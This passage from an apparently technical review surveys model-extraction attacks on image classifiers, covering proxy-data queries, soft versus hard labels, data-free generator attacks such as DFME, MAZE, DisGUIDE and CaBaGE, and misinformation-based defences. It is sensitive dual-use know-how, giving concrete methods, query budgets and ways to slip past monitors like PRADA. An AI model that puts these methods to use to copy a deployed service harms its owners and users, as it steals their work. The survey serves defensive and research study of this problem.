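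The result for soft labels is more surprising and seems to conflict with the 2025 review, where soft labels beat hard ones in every comparison. But only six papers had compared the two, and only one of them gave the attacker original data. The others queried with unrelated or generated images. Soft labels may matter less when the attacker has many samples from the victim's data distribution.

### Where the argument weakens

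The argument is about accuracy. A copy can't learn the victim's mistakes from true labels, so an attacker who wants the copy to agree with the victim has a reason to query it even if true labels are free. It is less clear how much the victim's answers help. Oliynyk and colleagues trained a copy on 45,000 of the victim's training images and tested both models on 10,000 others. The victim misclassified 639 of these, and the copy gave the same wrong answer on only about 135. A copy trained on true labels would also have shared some of the victim's mistakes, but the study did not include one for comparison.

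Jagielski and colleagues did make that comparison, using a victim trained on a billion Instagram images. Their attacker held ImageNet photographs and trained copies either on ImageNet's own labels or on the victim's soft labels. They scored the copies on their five most likely classes out of 1,000. With all 1.3 million photographs and ImageNet's labels, which require no queries, the larger copy reached 95.11% agreement with the victim and 93.70% accuracy. Training on the victim's labels instead raised these figures to 96.24% and 94.26%.

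The gain in accuracy is small, but it counts against the fourth premise, because the victim's soft labels were better than the free labels available to the attacker. The soft labels passed on a little of what the victim had learned from a billion images the attacker never saw.

Under laboratory conditions, soft labels can even reveal the classes of examples the attacker doesn't hold. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a network to memorise points randomly assigned to one of three classes. They then trained a second network on the first one's soft labels for 60% of the points and tested it on the other 40%. It classified about 50% of these correctly, compared with about 30% for a network trained on the class names alone. Since the classes were random, there was no pattern to learn, so the extra information must have come from the first network's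 probabilities.

In another test, the first network had memorised sums in modular arithmetic but had not yet learned the rule. With enough soft labels from it, the second network correctly answered all the memorised sums that were missing from its own training data. The effect depended on flattening the probabilities, which gave more weight to small differences between unlikely classes, and it faded as the soft labels came to resemble hard ones. An attacker can flatten the probabilities if the service returns precise values for every class. The result shows that a victim can supply more than labels for the attacker's own data, but the networks were small and the tasks artificial, so it does not show that services in use leak much this way.

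In Papernot and colleagues' attack, the attacker also queries the victim on altered copies of the data they already hold. A person would probably give a slightly altered 3 the same label as the original, but the victim may not, and the point at which its label changes helps the attacker locate its decision boundary. But Papernot and colleagues also note earlier work in which inputs designed to fool one model often fooled another trained separately on similar data. Some of their 84.24% success rate would therefore probably have been achieved even if the attacker had used true labels instead of the victim's.

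If the attacker can't buy true labels, the conclusion still holds, but it is much less reassuring for the owner. True labels can be much harder to get than the victim's, even when both give equal accuracy. A clinic with 20,000 undiagnosed photographs would need dermatologists, and sometimes biopsies, to label them. Some true labels don't exist at all. For example, no one knows whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. In such cases, the victim's labels may be the most valuable thing an attacker could take. But the attacker can't check them, and the copy will learn from any errors they contain.

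The argument is also weaker when the attacker has few samples. Shafran and colleagues found that soft labels did help in that case. Similarly, in the ImageNet experiment, the victim's labels raised the larger copy's accuracy by 1.3 points with a tenth of the photographs, compared with 0.6 points with all of them. These gains are far too small to make up for the missing samples. Jagielski and colleagues' attacker reached 53.35% on CIFAR-10 when training only on 250 queried images, even with soft labels, and needed the other 49,750 images to reach 87.98%. Attackers with only a few hundred real samples therefore often add images from elsewhere.

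## Extraction with real data from another source

An attacker can easily download a million photographs of dogs, cars and kitchens to use as proxy data, and a skin-lesion classifier will return a diagnosis for each one. Between 2018 and 2020, three research groups tested whether a copy could learn anything from such outputs. All three found that it could, though their attackers often had more help than the phrase "unrelated images" suggests.

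### Querying with public photographs

Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018), in *Copycat CNN*, assumed an attacker who has large public image collections but no images from the victim's source, and who sees only hard labels. They gathered about 3.4 million photographs from ImageNet and COCO and replaced the original labels with the victim's. The three victim models recognised facial expressions (seven classes), everyday objects (nine) and pedestrian crossings in satellite images (two). For comparison, they trained copies on a smaller set of same-task images from another source, once with the victim's labels and once with the true labels. The table shows accuracy averaged over the classes.

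| Victim's task | Victim | Public photographs, victim's labels | Same-task images, victim's labels | Same-task images, true labels | Both sets, victim's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 88.7% | 83.0% | 83.4% | 82.5% | 87.4% |
| Objects | 95.3% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 82.1% | 94.0% |
| Crossings | 95.8% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.8% | 95.1% |

The public photographs did about as well as the same-task images for faces and crossings, and better for objects. But they partly overlapped with the object task, because ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles. The copy that recognised facial expressions started from a network already trained on faces. Every copy also had its victim's architecture and started from the same kind of pre-trained weights.

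The object results are evidence against one premise of the labelling-oracle argument, that true labels are about as good as the victim's. On the same images, the victim's labels gave 90.0% and the true labels 82.1%. Correia-Silva and colleagues suggest that copying the victim's predictions, including its mistakes, may matter more than having correct labels. The way they enlarged the image sets may also have contributed to the gap. They made dozens of blurred, cropped and rotated versions of each image. Every version kept the original's true label even if the object was no longer recognisable, whereas the victim probably labelled each version separately.

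The researchers also copied a commercial service, Microsoft's Emotion API. Labelling all 3.4 million photographs cost $342 and took just under four days. The copy's accuracy on the test images was 34.1%, and the service's was 35.1%. The researchers did not measure how often the two gave the same answer, and accuracies this low are compatible with almost any level of agreement, so the result is weak evidence that the copy behaved like the service.

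*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) assumes an attacker who has no information about the victim's training data or architecture, or even about what the classes mean. If the victim classifies birds, for example, the attacker sees a list of probabilities but cannot tell which species each one belongs to. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz found that random images from a different distribution were enough to train a good copy. Using reinforcement learning to choose images during the attack saved queries in some settings. They put the cost of a reasonable copy of one image-analysis service at $30. Their attacker did have the advantage of receiving soft labels, and *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) lists another advantage, which is that the copy starts from a publicly available pre-trained network.

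In *ACTIVETHIEF*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) looked for ways to use fewer queries. They used 120,000 downscaled, unlabelled ImageNet photographs against victims that recognised handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 objects and traffic signs. The table shows agreement. "Selected" photographs are those picked by active learning, using the method that Oliynyk and colleagues later adapted.

| Queries | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
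|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 images of random noise | 20.56% | 10.62% | 45.53% |
| 10,000 photographs, chosen at random | 91.64% | 63.75% | 67.72% |
| 30,000 photographs, chosen at random | 97.36% | 76.82% | 83.84% |
| 30,000 photographs, selected | 98.18% | 78.36% | 86.71% |
| All 120,000 photographs | 98.54% | 84.99% | 93.68% |

Selection helped by one to three points at 30,000 queries, but soft labels helped much more. With hard labels, the best selection method for each victim reached 64.20% on CIFAR-10 and 72.71% on traffic signs after 10,000 queries. With soft labels, the same methods reached 77.29% and 86.90%, roughly the same as with hard labels and three times as many queries.

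Noise failed because the victim rarely or never assigned it to some of the classes, so the copy had few or no examples of them to learn from. Everyday photographs are varied enough that the victim's answers cover more classes. When Pal and colleagues queried the victim with CIFAR-10 images, which are less varied than ImageNet's, the copy consistently agreed with it less often.

### What the starting weights contribute

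A copy that starts from ImageNet weights already recognises many shapes and textures. Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021), in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, measured how much this pretraining contributed to the success of Orekondy and colleagues. Their victim classified photographs from Caltech-256, a set of about 30,000 pictures of objects, with 78.4% accuracy. After 10,000 queries, a copy that started from ImageNet weights reached 78.1%, while an identical network that started from random weights reached 20.1%.

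The queries in both attacks came from the victim's own dataset, so the choice of images can't explain the gap. A copy with random starting weights also did poorly with proxy data, reaching only 29.7% accuracy after 100,000 queries with ImageNet photographs against a stronger victim with 85.2% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues argue that when the victim and the copy are both built from the same pre-trained network, the attacker starts with substantial knowledge of the victim. A survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), reports another group's similar finding that the attack worked well provided both models used pre-trained networks.

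Pre-trained weights are not always necessary. Pal and colleagues retrained their substitutes from scratch in every round and still got 85% agreement on CIFAR-10, though it has only ten classes, compared with more than 250 in Caltech-256. But a company that builds a specialised model from private data may not start from a public network, so an attacker who copies that model may have to train the substitute from scratch through queries.

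### How close the proxy data has to be

Truong and colleagues tested the effect of the images more directly. They trained one victim on CIFAR-10 and another on SVHN, which contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. They copied each victim using its soft labels for several kinds of image, with at most 50,000 different images per attack. For each kind, they reported the best result from several training settings.

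| Images sent | CIFAR-10 victim (95.5%) | SVHN victim (96.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own dataset | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | – | 96.0% |
| SVHN | 66.6% | – |
| SVHN, digits from five classes only | – | 96.1% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

For the CIFAR-10 victim, the copy's accuracy fell steeply as the attacker's images became less similar to CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has different classes, but both datasets come from the same collection of small web photographs, and the copy lost only two points. Images of house numbers share CIFAR-10's size and colour format but not its subjects. Handwritten digits also differ in subject, and they are grey and had to be enlarged to fit. A copy trained on random noise did no better than guessing, which gives 10% with ten classes.

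The SVHN victim was far easier to copy. Photographs of animals and vehicles worked almost as well as house numbers, and even noise gave a copy with 84.1% accuracy. Both victims sorted 32-by-32-pixel colour images into ten classes, so neither the format nor the number of classes explains the difference. Truong and colleagues suggest that classifying digits is a simpler task and needs simpler internal features, which a copy can learn from almost any input. Shafran and colleagues also found SVHN easy to copy, since 5% of the training set was enough. In their tests on CIFAR-10, changing the victim network's size had little effect.

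The result for noise probably doesn't generalise, even to easy tasks. Pal and colleagues got only 20.56% agreement from noise on handwritten digits, though their attacker saw hard labels and used a different kind of noise. Zhang and colleagues sent noise to three victims that classified small pictures of clothing with 88% to 91% accuracy. Copies with the victim's own architecture reached 40.9%, 62.6% and 23.7% accuracy, while copies with a different architecture reached between 11.5% and 28.1%. An attacker who relies on noise may need to know the victim's architecture, but this knowledge matters less with better queries.

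Datasets differ in many ways at once, so a comparison between them can't measure the effect of distance alone. To vary it gradually, Truong and colleagues blended images from two datasets pixel by pixel. If $x_t$ is an image from the victim's dataset and $x_s$ one from the proxy dataset, the query is

$$x = (1-\lambda)\,x_t + \lambda\, x_s .$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the attacker sends pure CIFAR-10 images, and at $\lambda = 1$ pure house numbers or handwritten digits. In between, each query blends the two, such as a frog with a faint 7 across it. The copy's accuracy fell as $\lambda$ rose, for both proxy datasets. This supports the idea that the proxy data's closeness to the victim's data matters, but blends are an odd substitute for proxy data. No real collection consists of them, and an attacker who could make them would already have the victim's images.

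Truong and colleagues concluded that the closeness of the proxy data to the victim's training data is critical for complex tasks and much less important for simple ones. They also suspected that finding good proxy data for a complex task may cost nearly as much as training a model from scratch.

### Why answers to unfamiliar inputs are informative

A classifier processes every input with the same parameters, so those that respond to edges, colours and textures in a photograph of a lesion also process a picture of a beach. The victim's output for the beach picture is useless as a diagnosis, but it still depends on those parameters. A copy that reproduces enough such outputs may have to develop similar responses to edges and textures, which then also work on lesions.

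Zhang and colleagues tested extraction with whole classes missing from the queries. They copied a clothing classifier using its own training images without any ankle boots. The copy still recognised 92.9% of the ankle boots in the test set, presumably because the victim's soft labels for sneakers and sandals included some probability for boots. When they queried with only shirts and bags, the copy still recognised 68.7% of items from the other eight classes. When they also removed every shirt and bag to which the victim gave more than a 10% probability of belonging to a missing class, the figure fell to 16.9%, so the copy had learned about the missing classes mostly from these ambiguous images.

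The copy of the SVHN victim also reached 96.1% with digits from only five classes. This may be partly because house-number crops often show a neighbouring digit at the edge. Zhang and colleagues queried their clothing victim with handwritten digits, which have no overlap with clothing, and their copy classified 66.7% of clothing pictures correctly.

All of this requires the victim's behaviour outside its domain to be connected to its behaviour inside it. In the straight-line example of Shafran and colleagues, where customers only send points with $x$ between 20 and 80, a query near the unbroken boundary $y=\alpha x$ at $x=90$ tells the attacker as much about $\alpha$ as one at $x=50$. If the boundary breaks into $k$ separate straight pieces on each side of the customers' range, each piece has its own slope and intercept, so the number of unknowns is

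$$1 + 2 \times 2k = 1 + 4k,$$

which gives 1, 5 and 9 for $k = 0$, 1 and 2. Once the boundary is broken, a query at $x=90$ reveals nothing about $\alpha$.

### A victim that gives false answers

Shafran and colleagues then built this situation into real image and text classifiers. They put a second module beside the victim and sent each query to one or the other:

1. The victim processes the input. If its confidence in the top class is above a threshold, the customer receives the true answer.
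2. If the confidence is lower, the module compares the input with 50 reference points, five for each CIFAR-10 class, and finds the nearest.
3. Each reference point has a fixed false class. The module returns probabilities that resemble the victim's usual answers for that false class.

Similar inputs therefore tend to get the same false class, and the false answers statistically resemble real ones. The false boundaries are also about as smooth as the true ones, which matters because training tends to find smooth boundaries first, so a copy might fail to learn very jagged ones.

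This modification removed most of the benefit of proxy data. The attacker's accuracy fell close to what the in-distribution samples alone would have given, and sometimes below it. In the test with SVHN images, the copy also matched the false answers more often than chance, so it had used some of its capacity to learn them. The effect was weaker for some text queries, which shared many words with the victim's data.

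The experiment also showed that confidence can fail to identify unfamiliar inputs. The unmodified CIFAR-10 victim gave 59% of random-noise images a confidence above 90%. Shafran and colleagues had to flatten its probabilities before the threshold excluded nearly all the noise. Their estimate that a random image has a 0.00001% chance of being in-distribution uses these flattened probabilities, so it depends heavily on how they defined "in-distribution".

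Against ordinary victims, proxy data was most useful to attackers who had little else. Shafran and colleagues fixed the budget at 50,000 queries, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and let the attacker fill whatever the real training images left over with noise, SVHN or CIFAR-100. An attacker with 1% of the training set improved by up to 50%, and one with half of it by at most 1.4%. (They also tried images from Truong and colleagues' generator, with 20 million queries.)

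For the attacker with 1%, which is 500 images, the kind of filler and the kind of label both mattered a great deal:

| Training images held | Filler | Accuracy with hard labels | Accuracy with soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Random noise | 26.43% | 47.24% |
| 500 | SVHN | 68.14% | 75.33% |
| 5,000 | Random noise | 81.31% | 82.56% |

An attacker with 5,000 training images and no filler reached 79.21%, so adding 45,000 noise images raised the result by only about three points. Soft labels added 7 to 21 points for the attacker with 500 training images, but little more than one point for the attacker with 5,000.

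### Defences that misinform, and their limit

If attackers learn from a model's answers to unfamiliar inputs, its owner can try to make those answers useless. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) proposed such a defence in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, before Shafran and colleagues used a similar construction for measurement. Kariyappa and Qureshi had noticed that a CIFAR-10 victim model usually classified honest customers' images with high confidence and an attacker's CIFAR-100 images with much lower confidence.

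Their defence compares the victim's highest class probability, $y_{\max}$, with a threshold $\tau$. To separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs more sharply, they also trained the victim on a set of outlier images, with equal probabilities for all classes as the correct answer. A second network $M$ learns to give wrong answers. The customer receives a mixture of the two:

$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,V(x) + \alpha\, M(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\nu (y_{\max}-\tau)}}.$$

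With $\nu$ set to 1,000, the switch is almost abrupt. If $y_{\max}$ is 0.01 above the threshold, $M$ contributes less than 0.01%.

They reported that the defence lowered the copy's accuracy by up to 40% while reducing accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. Stronger protection reduced honest users' accuracy further. On a flower classifier with 98.2% accuracy, one setting limited the copy made by an attacker with ImageNet photographs to 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under an earlier defence that altered every answer. The same setting reduced honest users' accuracy to about 91%. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) later criticised existing defences, including this one, for their heavy computation and poor trade-offs.

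Kariyappa and Qureshi defend against a "data-limited" attacker, who lacks a large set of inputs representative of the victim's data. They note that an attacker with labelled in-distribution data could simply train on it. Neither case covers an attacker who has representative inputs but needs labels, such as the clinic with 20,000 undiagnosed photographs.

Such an attacker gets the same answers as everyone else. Suppose the defence judges each query separately and returns the top class $A(x)$ for input $x$, whoever sent it. An owner who promises customers an accuracy of at least $T$ needs

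$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_V}[A(x)=y] \ge T,$$

where $y$ is the true label. If the attacker's queries are also random samples from $D_V$, this is exactly the probability that a label in the attacker's training set is correct. An owner who promises 95% accuracy therefore gives the attacker labels that are at least 95% correct on average. Lowering that figure for the attacker lowers it equally for honest customers. Shafran and colleagues make the same point informally: no defence can stop an attacker who samples only from the victim's domain without damaging the model's answers there.

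Their modified CIFAR-10 victim shows how quickly the damage can grow. They did not intend it as a defence, and a better detector would do less harm, but the trade-off is of the same kind:

| Confidence threshold | Familiar images that get a false answer | Accuracy for honest users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.5% |
| 75% | 7.4% | 91.4% |
| 90% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 95% | 40.5% | 60.4% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 2.3% |

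With a confidence threshold, the honest users who get false answers are those whose inputs the victim classifies with low confidence. For the lesion classifier, these inputs might be rare conditions, ambiguous moles or photographs from a new camera. A doctor who most needed a warning of low confidence would instead get a false diagnosis that looked normal. An attacker who used active learning to pick uncertain images would also get more false answers than average, so choosing images at random might work better against such a defence.

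The limit applies only to the top class, so an owner can still distort or withhold the probabilities. But hard labels are enough for an attacker with plenty of in-distribution samples. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that a defence that preserved the top class was little better than no defence, even against attackers with proxy data.

Kariyappa and Qureshi also consider attackers who know about the misinformation. Such an attacker might keep only the confident answers, assuming they are true. They reply that the owner can adjust the probabilities until true and false answers look equally confident, and that an attacker with few familiar inputs would still need a much larger query budget. Shafran and colleagues add that an attacker who wanted to filter out unfamiliar inputs before sending them would need in-distribution data to build a detector. These replies are reasonable for an attacker who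 has only proxy data, but they don't help against the clinic.

An owner could instead judge customers by their query history and block anyone who sends too many unfamiliar inputs, or too many inputs overall. Each of the clinic's queries would look normal, but 20,000 in a week might not. Kariyappa and Qureshi object that this requires storing past queries and that an attacker can split the queries across several accounts. Proxy data can also evade some monitoring. PRADA, which checks whether the distances between a customer's queries follow a normal distribution, did not detect Pal and colleagues' attack because natural photographs pass that check.

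More recent work on defences still often assumes that the attacker lacks the victim's data. *D-ADD* (2025) describes attackers as typically having little or no access to it. But when Baltz and colleagues used the Knockoff Nets procedure in 2026, they gave the attacker a fifth of the dataset from which they had also drawn the victim's training data. A defence based on misinformation would have had to return the victim's true outputs for most queries from that fifth.

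## Extraction with generated queries alone

An attacker with no real images can query the victim with random noise, but a substitute model that Truong and colleagues trained this way against a CIFAR-10 classifier did no better than guessing. Data-free attacks therefore add a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. The attacker trains it during the attack to produce images that the substitute model can still learn from. Two groups developed this idea at about the same time. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) was the first published version, but later papers most often use the version by Truong and colleagues as a baseline.

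### Training on disagreement

Truong and colleagues' attack starts with a generator $G$ and a substitute model $S$, both with random parameters. It then alternates between two phases:

1. The attacker feeds random numbers $z$ into the generator to get an image $x = G(z)$ and compares the victim's answer with the substitute's. The attacker then adjusts the generator so that its images cause more disagreement.
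2. The attacker keeps the generator fixed, uses it to make new images and queries the victim with them. The attacker then adjusts the substitute to reduce the disagreement.

Both phases use the same measure of disagreement, $L$, so one formula covers the whole attack:

$$\min_{S}\ \max_{G}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)}\big[L\big(V(G(z)),\,S(G(z))\big)\big].$$

This resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to imitate a collection of real pictures while another learns to tell the imitations from the originals. A GAN's generator has a fixed set of pictures to imitate, whereas the generator's target in extraction changes as the substitute learns. Once the substitute matches the victim on one kind of image, that kind no longer causes disagreement, so the generator has to produce something else.

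The formula does not reward realistic images. Truong and colleagues saw no similarity between their generator's output and CIFAR-10 images. Against the skin-lesion classifier, the same attack would probably produce coloured patterns that the victim classifies as melanoma and the copy classifies as a harmless mole. The attacker relies on the victim using the same parameters for these patterns as for photographs of skin.

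### Measuring the disagreement

The usual choice for $L$ in distillation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. For $K$ classes it is

$$L_{\mathrm{KL}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}V_i(x)\log\frac{V_i(x)}{S_i(x)}.$$

Truong and colleagues instead added up the absolute differences between the two models' logits, $v_i$ for the victim and $s_i$ for the substitute:

$$L_{1}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}|v_i-s_i|.$$

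The choice matters because the attacker improves the generator by following the gradient of $L$, which gives the direction and rate at which $L$ changes as each pixel changes. Suppose the substitute is already close to the victim, so that $V_i = S_i(1+\delta_i)$ with every $\delta_i$ small. The two gradients are then

$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\sum_i \delta_i\,\nabla_x(V_i-S_i),\qquad \nabla_x L_1=\sum_i \mathrm{sgn}(v_i-s_i)\,\nabla_x(v_i-s_i).$$

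Every term of the first sum contains a $\delta_i$, so the gradient shrinks as the copy improves, and the generator gets less and less guidance. The second sum has a factor of plus or minus one in place of $\delta_i$. Truong and colleagues could not prove that the KL gradient is always smaller, but they measured both gradients during an attack and found that the KL gradient shrank much more.

With 20 million queries to the CIFAR-10 victim, the absolute difference gave a copy with 88.1% accuracy and KL divergence gave one with 76.7%. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, the accuracies after 2 million queries were 95.2% and 84.7%. Random noise achieved 84.1% on SVHN in a separate test, only slightly below KL divergence.

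Services usually return probabilities instead of logits, so the attacker has to estimate the logits. The logarithm of each probability equals the logit plus the same constant for every class. Subtracting the average of the logarithms removes this constant, provided the true logits average about zero, as they did in the three networks that Truong and colleagues checked. For the answer 0.90 cat, 0.09 dog and 0.01 horse, the logarithms are −0.11, −2.41 and −4.61, and the estimated logits are 2.27, −0.04 and −2.23. Without the subtraction, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 73.2%.

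### Estimating a gradient from answers

An attacker can train the substitute using only the victim's answers, but training the generator also requires knowing how those answers would change if the image changed slightly. The owner can calculate this from the victim's parameters, while an attacker has to estimate it from further queries.

The attacker sends an image, then sends it again after moving it a small distance $\epsilon$ in a random direction $u$, and checks whether the disagreement rose or fell. With $m$ random directions, the estimate is

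$$\hat\nabla_x L=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{L(x+\epsilon u_i)-L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i,$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and $\epsilon$ was 0.001. The attacker then passes this estimate back through the generator, whose parameters are known:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_G}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta_G}.$$

Only the first factor costs queries. Estimating the gradient for the generator's millions of parameters directly would cost far more.

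Sampling a single random direction out of 3,072 dimensions gives a very poor estimate of the gradient, but it was enough for the attack to work. Truong and colleagues reached 85% accuracy after about 10 million queries with one direction per image, and after 20 million with ten. The estimate does need the correct sign, because when they reversed the sign at random half the time, accuracy never rose above 20%.

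More directions also leave fewer queries for the substitute, because each image in the generator phase costs $m+1$ queries. If each round consists of $n_G$ generator steps and $n_S$ substitute steps, the share of queries that trains the substitute is

$$r=\frac{n_S}{n_S+(m+1)\,n_G}.$$

Truong and colleagues used five substitute steps for each generator step. With one direction, $r = 5/7$, or 71%, so the substitute learns from about 14 million of 20 million queries. With ten directions, $r = 5/16$, or 31%, and the substitute learns from about 6 million.

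The copy scored 88.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.5% for the victim, and another 10 million queries raised its score only to 89.9%. On SVHN, the copy was within one point of the victim's 96.2%. In the earlier tests with proxy data, Truong and colleagues had reached 93.5% on CIFAR-10 using at most 50,000 different CIFAR-100 photographs, so the data-free attack used 400 times as many inputs and produced a worse copy. The figure of 20 million also excludes the queries they used to find good training settings, and they thought the results could be sensitive to those settings.

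### The dispute over MAZE

Kariyappa and colleagues used the same two phases, with KL divergence and ten random directions. They added experience replay, which retrains the substitute on earlier queries and their stored answers. Replay requires no extra queries and raised accuracy by 7.3% on average. With batches of 128 images, each round used $128\times(11+5)=2{,}048$ queries. After 30 million queries, they reported accuracies of 89.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with the victim's 92.26%, and 94.32% on SVHN, compared with the victim's 95.25%.

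Truong and colleagues could not reproduce this. Their implementation of MAZE reached 45.6% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 20 million queries, and 91.1% on SVHN with 2 million. They add that the MAZE researchers declined to share their code. The two groups also disagree about the gradient estimate, since Kariyappa and colleagues found that using a single direction made the CIFAR-10 copy worse.

The choice of loss can't explain the whole gap, because Truong and colleagues' own attack reached 76.7% with KL divergence. Something else in the implementation must have mattered, perhaps a detail missing from the MAZE paper. The failed reproduction is therefore weak evidence that the original figure was wrong. Even so, *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, by Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, listed 45.6% for MAZE in a table comparing it with their 2022 attack.

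Truong and colleagues published their code, and others have had mixed results with their method. Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024), in *MisGUIDE*, ran it and got 88.4% on CIFAR-10. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, got only 59.09% with 30 million queries. They had stopped scaling the victim's inputs to the generator's output range of −1 to 1, because they thought an attacker would rarely know the victim's exact range. They also report a generator learning rate 200 times higher than the original, so the change in scaling may not be the only cause of the lower result.

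### Copying from hard labels

Estimating gradients from small changes works badly with hard labels. Moving an image by 0.001 almost never changes its top class, so the estimated gradient is almost always zero. Sanyal and colleagues avoided the problem by using the substitute's gradients instead of the victim's. The attacker can calculate the substitute's gradients exactly, without querying the victim, and they become a better guide as the substitute improves.

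Their attack, DFMS-HL, trains the generator towards two goals. The first is to make images that resemble a reference collection. In the data-free version, this consists of 50,000 computer-drawn pictures of triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles. The second is to cover all the victim's classes. If $\alpha_j$ is the average probability that the substitute gives class $j$ over a batch of images, the generator minimises

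$$L_{\mathrm{div}}=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\alpha_j\log\alpha_j.$$

For ten classes, this term is 0 if every image is confidently assigned to the same class and −2.30 if the classes are equally common. Without it, some classes hardly appeared among the generated images, so the copy had few examples to learn them from. Adding the term raised accuracy by about six points in a test on a smaller victim network.

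DFMS-HL reached 84.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 8 million hard-label queries. An earlier hard-label method used 4 billion queries and reached 50.18% against a slightly weaker victim. A soft-label variant of DFMS reached 91.24% with 20 million queries. The attack did much worse with more classes. On the 100-class CIFAR-100, the copy reached 43.56%, compared with the victim's 78.52%. Replacing the drawn shapes with real CIFAR-10 photographs raised the copy's accuracy to 72.83%.

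### Disagreement between two substitutes

*DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) trains two substitutes at once and has the generator produce images on which they disagree. If the substitutes assign different classes to an image, they cannot both match the victim, so the victim's answer will correct at least one of them. Because the attacker owns both substitutes, it can calculate the generator's gradient exactly without querying the victim. All the queries go to training the substitutes, so $r$ is 100%.

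DisGUIDE's method is close to that of Freund and colleagues, who queried only inputs on which two candidate models disagreed. But they drew those inputs from the real distribution, and their guarantee depended on it. DisGUIDE's generator can produce images that cause disagreements no real photograph would cause. It is also not trained to produce images on which both copies make the same mistake.

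DisGUIDE adds a class-diversity term and experience replay. Rosenthal and colleagues reported that it needed up to 64.95% fewer queries than the previous best attack to reach the same accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it reached 94.02% accuracy with 20 million soft-label queries and 87.93% with 8 million hard-label queries.

*CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended it in three ways. The new method used eight generators, so that one failing generator would not spoil all the queries. It generated 1,000 images for every 250 it sent, favouring images that balanced the classes and images on which the substitutes disagreed. It also replayed old queries in equal numbers per class and kept the hardest ones longest. On CIFAR-10, CaBaGE reached 94.36% with soft labels and 89.28% with hard labels, on the same budgets as DisGUIDE. On CIFAR-100, 10 million queries gave 75.96% with soft labels, close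 to the victim's 77.52%, and 64.45% with hard labels.

Rosenthal and colleagues also measured agreement, which most papers on data-free extraction leave out. With soft labels, the copies agreed with their victims on 97.32% of CIFAR-10 test images and 89.56% of CIFAR-100 test images. With hard labels, agreement fell to 90.98% and 70.54%. An attacker who wanted to find inputs that fool the victim would therefore lose much more from hard labels when there are many classes.

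### Smaller query budgets

Even 8 million queries is far more than most attacks with real images use. *IDEAL* (2022) proposed using only the substitute to train the generator and sending each generated image to the victim once, for a hard label. It reported good copies from few queries, including a gain of 33.46% on handwritten digits over Truong and colleagues' attack.

In their CaBaGE paper, Rosenthal and colleagues report that IDEAL's published code undercounted queries. The code altered stored images before sending them to the victim again, but counted all the versions of an image as one query. For most datasets it also sent a mirrored version, which doubled the true number. For CIFAR images it also shifted the picture to one of nine positions horizontally and vertically, which with mirroring allows $9\times9\times2=162$ versions of each image. A stated budget of 250,000 queries could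 mean as many as 40.5 million.

They removed the alterations and reran IDEAL, DisGUIDE and CaBaGE with exactly 250,000 hard-label queries against a CIFAR-10 victim with 93.85% accuracy. The copies reached 20.40%, 18.05% and 26.03% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Easier tasks needed fewer queries. With 25,000, CaBaGE reached 94.49% on one handwritten-digit victim but only 57.13% on a second that was almost as accurate as the first, so the victim's architecture can matter as much as the task.

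Real images are far more efficient at this scale. In Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments, a copy with random starting weights reached 50.41% on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 queries with the victim's training images. The copy trained with 250,000 generated images scored lower, though the networks and training methods differ.

### Copies that get worse during the attack

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues found that the accuracy of DisGUIDE's copy swung widely, from 51.43% after 7.4 million queries to 74.10% after 8.8 million. An attacker without real images cannot see these swings and may stop when accuracy is low. Nguyen and colleagues think the swings occur because the generator constantly changes, so the copy is trained on new kinds of image and forgets what it learned from older ones.

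Their attack, MetaDFME, keeps a base generator that changes more gradually. In each round, the attacker makes a temporary copy of it and trains that copy for two steps to produce disagreement between two substitutes. The temporary generator, with parameters $\hat\theta_G$, makes the queries. The attacker then moves the base generator part of the way towards it:

$$\theta_G \leftarrow \theta_G+\epsilon\,(\hat\theta_G-\theta_G),$$

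where $\epsilon$ is now a learning rate. The base generator keeps what the successful images of many rounds have in common, so the queries change less from one round to the next.

With 10 million hard-label queries on CIFAR-10, MetaDFME's copy reached 85.24% accuracy, compared with 81.82% for DisGUIDE's. The gap was larger over the second quarter of the query budget, when MetaDFME's copy averaged 76.37% and DisGUIDE's averaged 61.20%, so an attacker who had to stop early would gain the most from MetaDFME. But MetaDFME's final result depended on the number of training steps for the temporary generator. The 85.24% result used two steps, while one step gave 81.00% and five gave 83.22%. Nguyen and colleagues could choose two because they had test images, which their attacker would lack.

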